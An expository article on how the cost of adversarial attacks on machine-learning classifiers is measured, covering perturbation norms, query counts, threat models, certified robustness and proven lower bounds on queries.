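# Perturbation size and query count as measures of the cost of adversarial attacks

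## Perturbation size and query count, and why researchers adopted them

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels an email as spam or legitimate, and an image classifier labels a photograph with the name of the object in it. Designers build most classifiers today by fitting a machine-learning model to a large set of labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand. An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a model give the wrong label. People usually create one by slightly changing an ordinary input that the model labels correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

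Researchers use two numbers to describe how hard a model is to fool. The first is the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the original input and the altered one. The second is the number of queries, where a query is one input that the attacker submits to the model and the answer that comes back. Both numbers are older than the current generation of neural networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who has written an ideal sales message and wants to get it past a filter. Every change makes the message less persuasive, so they defined the attacker's cost as a weighted sum of the changes. They asked whether the spammer could find a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost without sending an unreasonable number of test messages, and they proved that the spammer can do this for simple linear filters.

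### What the attacker wants and sees

A claim that a model is hard to fool means little unless the attacker is specified. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that are classified as benign and may not care about the opposite error.

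A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Query count does not limit white-box attackers, who can run their own copy of the model as often as they like. Evaluators who want to report the effort behind a white-box test instead count model passes (single forward or backward computations through the model).

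Black-box systems differ in how much information they return. Suppose a system returns "cat, 0.93" for a picture and "cat, 0.92" after a tiny change to it. The attacker learns from the lower score that the change pushed in a useful direction. If the system had returned only the label, the attacker would have seen "cat" both times and learned almost nothing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that researchers should pay more attention to the label-only case because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, found that, among commercial systems, Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability, a Google image service returned scores for the top few labels, and Google Photos showed labels without scores.

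The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the classifier returns. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one image classifier, with the same limit on perturbation size each time. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw all the scores, 49,624 when the attacker saw only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million when the attacker saw only the top label. A query count should therefore be reported with a description of what the attacker could see. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it on the target, which takes few or no queries to the target.

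### Four ways to measure a perturbation

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A perturbation is a list of the same length, holding the amount added to each entry. A norm is a rule that turns that list into a single number, and four such rules are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that changed. (Mathematicians would not strictly call it a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.)
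- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ2 is straight-line length: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

Suppose an attack adds the perturbation (0.1, 0, −0.2) to an input with three entries. It changes two entries, so ℓ0 = 2. The absolute changes add up to ℓ1 = 0.3, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is ℓ2 = √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22, and the largest absolute change is ℓ∞ = 0.2.

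| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, −0.2) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is the smallest perturbation by ℓ0 and the largest by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An attacker who must keep ℓ0 low will therefore make a few changes of any strength, while one who must keep ℓ∞ low will make faint changes everywhere. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) describes the norms by the kind of deformation each encourages. The choice of norm also matters to the defender, since a model that resists changes spread across the input may be substantially weaker against sparse ones, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

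Most evaluations fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation they allow in a stated norm. For small images, a very common budget is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. Under this budget, a red value of 120 may move anywhere between 112 and 128, and every other value in the image may also change by up to 8 steps at the same time. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, has 3,072 values per image, and a perturbation that uses the full budget on each of them has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists 8/255 as the intended budget of two well-known CIFAR-10 defences, both of which use adversarial training (training a model on inputs altered to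 fool it). It lists 16/255 for three defences on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

### From single inputs to a score for the model

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x, y for the correct label, and δ for a perturbation. The minimum adversarial distance of an input is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on it:

$$d(x,y)=\min\{\,\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta)\neq y\,\}$$

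An input that the model already gets wrong has distance zero. Over a test set of N inputs, evaluators report either the average of these distances,

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i,y_i),$$

or their median. The alternative is to fix the budget and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within it:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

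The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

These measures are closely related, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distance exceeds ε. If five test images have minimum distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.38, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at a budget of 0.1. The median distance is 0.04, but the average is 0.10 because of the one image at 0.38. The robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, contains all of this information. The median is the budget at which the curve drops through one half, and the average is the area under it. *Adversarial Frontiers* criticizes benchmarks for tending to report only one point on the curve, at an arbitrary ε.

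Nobody computes these quantities exactly for a large network. Evaluators instead run attacks and record the results. When an attack fails, a better one might have succeeded, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the reported figure and the true distances can be shorter. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's answer on a given input, so it gives a lower bound on the true distance for that input.

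Papers also measure distance differently. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared ℓ2 length divided by the number of entries. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure the distance at which the model's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong. Readers have to check for such differences before comparing figures from two papers.

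### How researchers chose the norms

In the spam literature, distance represented the attacker's cost. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, generalised Lowd and Meek's cost function to all weighted norms. They thought weighted ℓ1 especially suitable for spam, since it counts each change by its size and can give more weight to the parts a spammer most needs, such as the link to the product. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) states that, in general, distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Its examples are the number of words changed in a spam message and the growth in size of a malicious PDF, since a bigger file spreads more slowly and infects fewer machines.

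Image researchers adopted the same mathematics but gave it a different meaning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to describe adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the perturbation of least ℓ2 length that makes the network give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They did not specifically justify the choice of ℓ2. They were concerned with the common assumption in computer vision that a tiny change to an image does not normally change what it shows and so should not change the model's answer. For every image they tried, they found an almost identical-looking copy that the network got wrong.

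Measuring designed changes and random noise on a common scale let them state how much more damaging the designed changes are. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, designed changes that typically altered each pixel by about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the images were still classified correctly.

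Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, switched to the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any entry of the input. They reasoned that a camera or file format that stores 8 bits per value discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two inputs differently if no entry changes by more than that. The ℓ∞ norm was also mathematically convenient, because for a linear model the most damaging perturbation of a given ℓ∞ size has a simple formula.

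The argument from precision justifies very few of the perturbation sizes that researchers went on to use, even in the same paper. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.007 for an ImageNet picture, which matched the smallest bit of the image encoding. For MNIST it used ε = 0.25, more than sixty times the precision of an 8-bit pixel. A footnote justified this larger size on the grounds that the digits are essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered ones without difficulty. The now customary 8/255 is eight steps of precision, so it too has to be justified by what people can see or read.

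In an appendix, Fawzi and colleagues wrote that, ideally, the norm and threshold would be chosen so that every image within the threshold has the same true class as the original. Szegedy and colleagues had not derived a threshold. Fawzi and colleagues proposed one tenth of the average ℓ2 distance from a training image to the nearest one of the opposite class. They described all of these choices as proxies for perceptibility and change of class.

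Fawzi and colleagues also disputed an argument for ℓ∞ that Goodfellow had made in a 2015 talk. An ℓ2 budget of 3.96 on MNIST is large enough to turn a natural 3 into a natural 7. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a perturbation of that length corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.14, which is too small to allow that change, and Goodfellow concluded that ℓ∞ was the better norm. Fawzi and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair because the ℓ∞ region is a minute part of the ℓ2 region and so contains fewer images that belong to another class. Regions of equal volume would allow an ℓ∞ budget of roughly 0.3. They still expected ℓ∞ to work better on MNIST, because the images are nearly binary, but they constructed a counterexample with pale grey pictures of sports balls and an umbrella. Any two of these pictures differ by less than 0.11 in ℓ∞, so an ℓ∞ budget of that size cannot separate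 them, but an ℓ2 region of the same volume can. They concluded that no norm is right for every application. The field nevertheless settled on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 for images.

### What a norm does for an evaluation

Researchers adopted perturbation size partly because it lets them test robustness without relabeling images. A test needs the correct label for every altered input, and people can't label every image an attack tries. If small changes don't alter the true class, the original label applies to every image within the perturbation budget, so the test can run automatically. This assumption about the data can fail if the budget is too large. An adversarial image is invalid if it is within the budget but no longer shows the class it is labeled as.

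A norm also makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, which Carlini and colleagues regard as the main scientific purpose of a threat model. Their example is a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5. A single misclassified input at an ℓ2 distance of 1.4 refutes that claim. A misclassified input at a distance well over 1.5 may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim, even if every pixel changed by less than 0.1. If the defence were only claimed to resist "subtle" changes, defender and critic could disagree about whether each image was a counterexample.

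Fixed budgets let different groups compare results. Dong and colleagues could run 15 attack methods and 16 models through one benchmark because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ mean the same thing for all of them. A fixed budget also makes robustness computable in principle. Within 8/255, each value of an 8-bit image has at most 17 possible settings, so someone could in principle check every altered version of a CIFAR-10 picture. The number of versions has nearly 3,800 digits, so researchers rely on attacks or proofs instead.

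None of this requires the norm to model attackers or human vision well, and its users mostly admit that it does neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concedes that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are imperfect models of perception but keeps them because each gives an explicit threat model. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based threat model "highly limited" and note the mismatch with real threats that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised in 2018, but they still recommend work on it as a useful exercise. Research on language models gives some support to this recommendation. *Position* (2025), which argues that security research on those models is making no progress, describes resistance to norm-bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. It considers the newer language-model problems worse, partly because researchers cannot define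 them as clearly.

### What a query costs

The reasons for counting queries are more practical, since an attacker has to pay for queries and wait for the answers. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400 on Clarifai, which charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Services also answer slowly and limit how often a customer may send queries. At ten answers a second, a million queries take nearly 28 hours, and the label-only attack's 2.7 million take more than three days.

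These are modest amounts of money and time for a determined attacker, so the risk of detection is probably the stronger reason. Nelson and colleagues, who wanted attacks with as few queries as possible, noted that starting the search from the attacker's real message makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer. They set covertness aside to analyse the best possible attack, but expected many real attackers to need it.

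In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) aimed to minimise the number of queries. To test a message against a spam filter, the attacker has to send an email, and each one may ruin the account that sent it. They therefore reversed the usual problem by limiting the perturbation to an ℓ1 budget and looking for a message that passes the filter in the fewest queries. Their method used all previous answers to choose the next message to try. Against a small neural network, with a budget of 10, it needed 16 queries on average, while random guessing needed over 400. The experiment was preliminary, the filter returned scores, and random guessing is a weak baseline. It does show a trade-off between perturbation size and query count, since their method's advantage was greatest when the perturbation budget was small. A query count is incomplete unless it is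 reported with both the permitted perturbation and what the system returned.

If the attacker fears detection, flagged queries (those the target system classifies as forbidden content) should weigh more than the rest, but a simple total weighs all queries equally. An email that the filter stops is evidence against the sender, while one that it lets through looks like ordinary mail.

### Three purposes of a robustness test

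Whether perturbation size or query count is a good measure depends on why someone is testing. Carlini and colleagues distinguish three purposes: to defend a system against attackers, to find out how it behaves in the worst case, and to compare machines with humans.

To be useful for defence, a measure has to track the attacker's costs and constraints. Perturbation size tracks them fairly well for spam, where each altered word weakens the sales pitch, but poorly for malware, where the author can rewrite as much of the file as necessary as long as the program still does its harm.

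Worst-case testing can be useful even when no attacker is expected. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. If even a deliberate search fails, that is strong evidence of reliability. In such a test, the perturbation budget defines a set of disturbances, which should cover those the system will meet. The number of queries doesn't measure the cost to an attacker, because there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to imagine an attacker who will spend whatever time is needed.

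When researchers compare machines with humans, the main finding is that a change people barely notice can reduce a machine's accuracy to the level of guessing. A norm is useful for this comparison to the extent that it tracks what people notice, and the attacker's budget doesn't matter.

A defender can therefore improve one number without changing the other. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same network in all three settings, so each image's minimum adversarial distance stayed the same. Hiding the network's scores raised the median number of queries more than two hundredfold. An operator worried about fees, delays and detection would count that as protection, even though the network's worst case had not changed.

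## What mathematics proves about distance and queries

For a linear classifier, the minimum adversarial distance has an exact formula. The classifier multiplies each entry of the input x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The resulting score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of the score, and the inputs with a score of zero form the boundary between the labels.

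Suppose an input has a score of 10. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs the smallest δ for which w·δ = −10. (This brings the input exactly to the boundary, and a slightly longer perturbation changes the label.) Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

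Mathematicians call ℓq the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Some perturbation always turns the inequality into an equality, so the distance to the boundary is

$$d_p(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a robustness guarantee for ℓ2 perturbations, and *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives one for ℓp perturbations with every p ≥ 1.

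For example, a linear classifier has weights w = (3, 4) and a decision boundary at score 0, and the attacker starts from an input that scores 10. In ℓ2, the weight vector has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the attacker reaches it by subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from the input. In ℓ∞, the attacker can change both entries equally. The weights add up to 7, so subtracting 10/7 ≈ 1.43 from each entry is enough. In ℓ1, it is best to change only the entry with the largest weight, which gives a distance of 10/4 = 2.5.

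Now suppose a second model, with weights (5, 0), also gives this input a score of 10:

| Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| (5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The models are equally hard to fool in ℓ2, but the second is harder to fool in ℓ∞ and easier to fool in ℓ1. Even for two-entry inputs, then, which model is more robust depends on the norm.

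The formula also helps explain why designed perturbations can be much shorter than random ones. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation points straight at the boundary, whereas a random one in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise longer than its minimum adversarial distance by a factor proportional to √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55.

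A classifier's accuracy does not determine how far inputs lie from its decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues constructed small square pictures containing one vertical or one horizontal line, then brightened every pixel of the vertical pictures slightly and darkened every pixel of the horizontal ones by the same amount. A linear classifier can label every picture correctly by adding up the pixels' brightness. But with 25 pixels and a shift of 0.01, the pictures' average ℓ2 distance from its boundary is only 0.05, and no other perfectly accurate linear classifier has a larger average distance on this task. A model that gives every input the same label may often be wrong, but no perturbation changes its answer because it has no boundary.

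### Lower bounds for models that are not linear

Deep networks have curved or jagged boundaries, so the exact formula fails. A version of it still gives a lower bound if there is a known limit on how steeply the scores change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes the constant as a bound on the slope.

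Suppose a network computes a score f for each class and predicts class c. An attacker who wants class j has to close the gap between the two scores. If that gap has Lipschitz constant L_j, closing it takes a perturbation of at least the gap divided by L_j. The class that is easiest to reach sets the bound, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018):

$$d_p(x)\ \ge\ \min_{j\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

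If the gap is 2 and the constant is 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the label. For a linear model, the constant is the dual norm of the weights, and the bound equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

Sometimes the known constant K limits how fast the whole list of scores can change, rather than how fast each gap can. The gap may then close faster than K, because one score can fall while another rises. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) accounts for this by applying Hölder's inequality again, which gives a guaranteed radius of the gap divided by 2^(1/q)·K. In ℓ2, the extra divisor is √2.

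These bounds can be very loose. For example, suppose a score for one-dimensional inputs is −1 left of −0.1, +1 right of 0.1, and rises in a straight line in between, with a slope of 10. An input at 3 is 3 units from the boundary, but the Lipschitz bound guarantees only 0.1, which is the input's score of 1 divided by the maximum slope of 10. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) objects to global constants because an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions, and the sharp transitions between them determine the constant. It instead uses a local constant, computed only over a ball around the input. In the example, the score is flat within 2.9 units of the input, so the local calculation guarantees 2.9.

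Large networks lose more precision because the usual method multiplies the layers' constants. If the bound for each of ten layers is 20% too high, the product is about six times too high and the guaranteed distance is about six times too short. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the constant small during training and include the certification procedure in the training objective.

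*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant* considers data in which inputs with opposite labels are at least a distance c apart. A function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify all of these inputs correctly and guarantee each label against perturbations of size up to c/2, far larger than the methods of 2018 could guarantee. The paper attributes this gap to underfitting, since the certificates were about as poor on the training data as on new data. The proof establishes that such a function exists but doesn't provide a way to train it.

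### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without any analysis of the network's internals. It turns an existing classifier into a new, smoothed one. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the original is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

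$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem by finding the worst-case original classifier. In the two-class case, among all classifiers that give label A with probability 0.9 under the noise, the worst is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of length r lowers its probability of answering A to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = 0.64 when σ = 0.5. This classifier is a counterexample to any larger radius, so the formula cannot be improved if only the two probabilities are known.

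The formula gives the correct radius for the linear model from earlier, whose input lay 2 units from the boundary in ℓ2. Noise with σ = 1 leaves that input on the same side with probability Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, for which the formula gives a radius of exactly 2.

The certificate uses ℓ2 because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. Nobody derived this choice of norm from what attackers do.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be far more fragile. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk of an invalid certificate. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

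Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. A graph of certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at that radius, even for a model with no decision boundary nearby.

### Why the exact distance is usually unknown

Suppose a correctly labelled input has a certificate of 0.3, and an attack on it succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.9. The input's minimum adversarial distance is then between 0.3 and 0.9, so we can't tell from these results whether the model is robust on that input at a budget of 0.5.

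Whole test sets work the same way:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}$$

If 40 of 100 images are correctly labelled and certified, and 65 survive every attack the evaluators try, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 65%. The 25 images that survive without a certificate may or may not be robust. Most certification methods are conservative and may fail to certify a safe input, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists.

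Exact methods exist for the many networks built from ReLU units, each of which outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. As long as the pattern of active units stays fixed, the network is linear and the distance formula applies. According to Croce and Hein, the formula gives the exact distance if the nearest decision boundary is closer than the edge of this linear region. Otherwise the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, and the search has to continue in neighbouring regions.

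The difficulty is the number of regions. A network with just 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10³⁰. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that exact certification is NP-complete, which in practice means running time can grow exponentially with network size. They cite results from a 2021 competition in which leading methods took as long as five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network.

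### Converting a distance from one norm to another

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation with d entries is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times as large. It is smallest when only one entry changes and largest when all entries change by the same magnitude. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can therefore have an ℓ2 norm anywhere from 0.03 to 1.74.

The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lies well inside that range, so neither this budget nor the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 contains the other. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. A model that resists ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single value by half the brightness range.

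Croce and Hein deliberately studied budgets of this kind. On normally trained models, their ℓ1 attacks found no adversarial examples within the ℓ∞ budget, and their ℓ∞ attacks found none within the ℓ1 budget. A defence against one set of examples may therefore have no effect on the other.

Croce and Hein also showed that two guarantees can imply more together than they do separately. Suppose a model is safe against changes up to 3 in ℓ1 and up to 0.03 in ℓ∞. For an arbitrary model with 3,072 inputs, this guarantees safety only up to about 0.06 in ℓ2. For a linear model, the ℓ2 guarantee rises to 0.3, because safety at two points implies safety everywhere on the line between them. They used this to train ReLU networks with wide linear regions around the training inputs, and obtained the first networks with useful guarantees in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at once.

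### How many queries an attack needs

An attacker who sees only labels can find a boundary cheaply. Suppose the model labels one image "cat" and another image, 10 units away, "dog". The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the uncertainty, so the number needed to find a crossing to within 0.01 is

$$\left\lceil\log_2\frac{10}{0.01}\right\rceil=10$$

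Nelson and colleagues give the general formula and note that no other method has a better worst case. But the search covers only one line, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance. The distance may be much shorter in another direction.

Finding that direction takes more queries. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the input. The simplest way is to query the original image once, then query it once per entry with only that entry slightly changed. This takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, and 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

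Against a linear model, these queries reveal all the weights. The attacker can then work out the shortest perturbation for every other input without further queries, so the average number of queries per input falls as more inputs are attacked. A network's gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker estimates it again before each small step. Ten steps on CIFAR-10 would take 30,730 queries by this method.

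A query count applies only to the attack method that produced it. If one attack succeeds after 50,000 queries, the most efficient attack needs at most 50,000 and may need far fewer. When a better method appears, a published count can overstate the number of queries needed, even if the model hasn't changed. For example, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a label-only method that outperforms earlier ones, especially when few queries are available.

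### What it takes to prove a lower bound on queries

Proving that an attacker needs many queries is difficult because the attacker could always guess a successful perturbation on the first attempt. The minimum adversarial distance depends on the model and the input, but the number of queries also depends on what the attacker already knows, so a useful lower bound on queries has to state what the attacker does not know.

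Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made in training. After querying the classifier for labels, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause, with 99% probability, at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

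Their main theorem uses a counting argument. Each answer is one of two labels, so q queries produce at most 2^q sequences of answers, and therefore at most 2^q plans of attack. Suppose any single plan works against at most one in a million of the models that training might have produced. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker then needs at least log₂(990,000) queries, which rounds up to 20.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Głuch and Urbanke considered data on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary has bends that depend on individual examples. They proved that an attacker who wants to come within a fixed factor of the maximum damage to this classifier needs a number of queries at least proportional to the size of the training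 set. A linear classifier trained on the same data has a straight boundary, which an attacker can determine by finding two points on it with two binary searches, however large the training set is.

They also studied a quadratic neural network that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack. They argue that an attack needs at least on the order of d queries. They prove this for a simplified version of the network's errors and conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack.

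Another of their theorems shows that an attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries, where δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate under attack, and C allows for errors being more likely on some inputs than on others. Earlier experiments with the concentric spheres, in 500 dimensions, gave estimates of 10⁻²⁰ for δ and one half for η. Even with C = 1, the guaranteed minimum is then only 64 queries.

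Measured attacks on image networks take thousands or millions of queries. The proofs cover different models and tasks, but the gap between measured and proven query counts suggests that little security can currently be proved this way. The proofs also depend on secrecy. If training involves no randomness and the attacker has the training set, the attacker can rebuild the model and needs no queries.

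Nelson and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs to find a perturbation close to the smallest possible. They studied filters whose blocked region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the worst case, every method needs at least as many queries as there are features. If the attacker measures perturbation size in ℓ1, a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features is enough. In ℓ2, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features, coming within 10% of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation can take at least seven million queries.

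The difference comes from the shapes of the norms. The set of points within a given ℓ1 distance has only two corners per feature. If the set of points the filter blocks is convex and includes all the corners, it also includes everything between them, so the attacker can rule out the whole ℓ1 set by querying only the corners. The corresponding set for ℓ2 distance is a ball, which has no corners, and approximating it in many dimensions takes an enormous number of points.

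An attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can avoid most of these queries. With 20 features, 40 search directions are enough to come within about 4.5 times the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. The seven million queries are for getting close to the smallest, and a spammer may be content with any message that passes the filter and still sells the product. The bound is also for the hardest filter in the family, and a particular filter may be much easier to evade.

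### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

A certificate holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers disagree about how much security that provides. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that certificates may amount to "security theater". Mangal and colleagues defended work on ℓp certification in 2023.

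Cullen and colleagues' most basic complaint is that a certificate applies to the model's answer whether or not that answer is right. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify every input to a radius of 0.34, although the classifier is useless. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside a region where the model gives the wrong label.

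Mangal and colleagues seem to prove the opposite. They consider a system that answers only when it can certify that the model's label stays the same within a distance ε of the input it received. They prove that no input the system answers is an adversarial example, because the original input lies within ε of the received one and so gets the same label.

The two claims are compatible because the proof assumes that the attacker moved the input by at most ε. If ε is 0.5 and the attacker moves an image by 0.3, a certified answer matches the answer for the original image. If the attacker moves it by 1.2, the image may end up well inside the wrong region and still receive a valid certificate of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who are known to stay within the bound. The remaining disagreement is about how often defenders can know this, which cannot be settled by a theorem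 about the model.

Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy in testing is a lower limit on the expected accuracy under any attack within the budget. This requires inputs from different classes to lie at least 2ε apart, and the true label to stay the same within ε of each input. They point to evidence that standard datasets meet the separation condition. The result is still strong because it covers all attacks within the budget, not only those that were tried.

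They admit that norm limits describe real attackers poorly. A real attacker may make changes well outside the budget, and may also lack the control over every pixel that the budget assumes. They defend the ℓp condition as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. This defense is convincing when attackers can edit the input file directly, since a model that fails against tiny edits also fails against attackers who are free to make larger ones. It is weaker when the attacker can only place an object in front of a camera.

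Mangal and colleagues think researchers cannot, at least in general, certify something closer to what people perceive than a norm. Nobody can formally define "looks the same", and a second model trained to judge similarity could be fooled too. This explains why certification relies on norms, but it does not make a norm a better description of an attacker.

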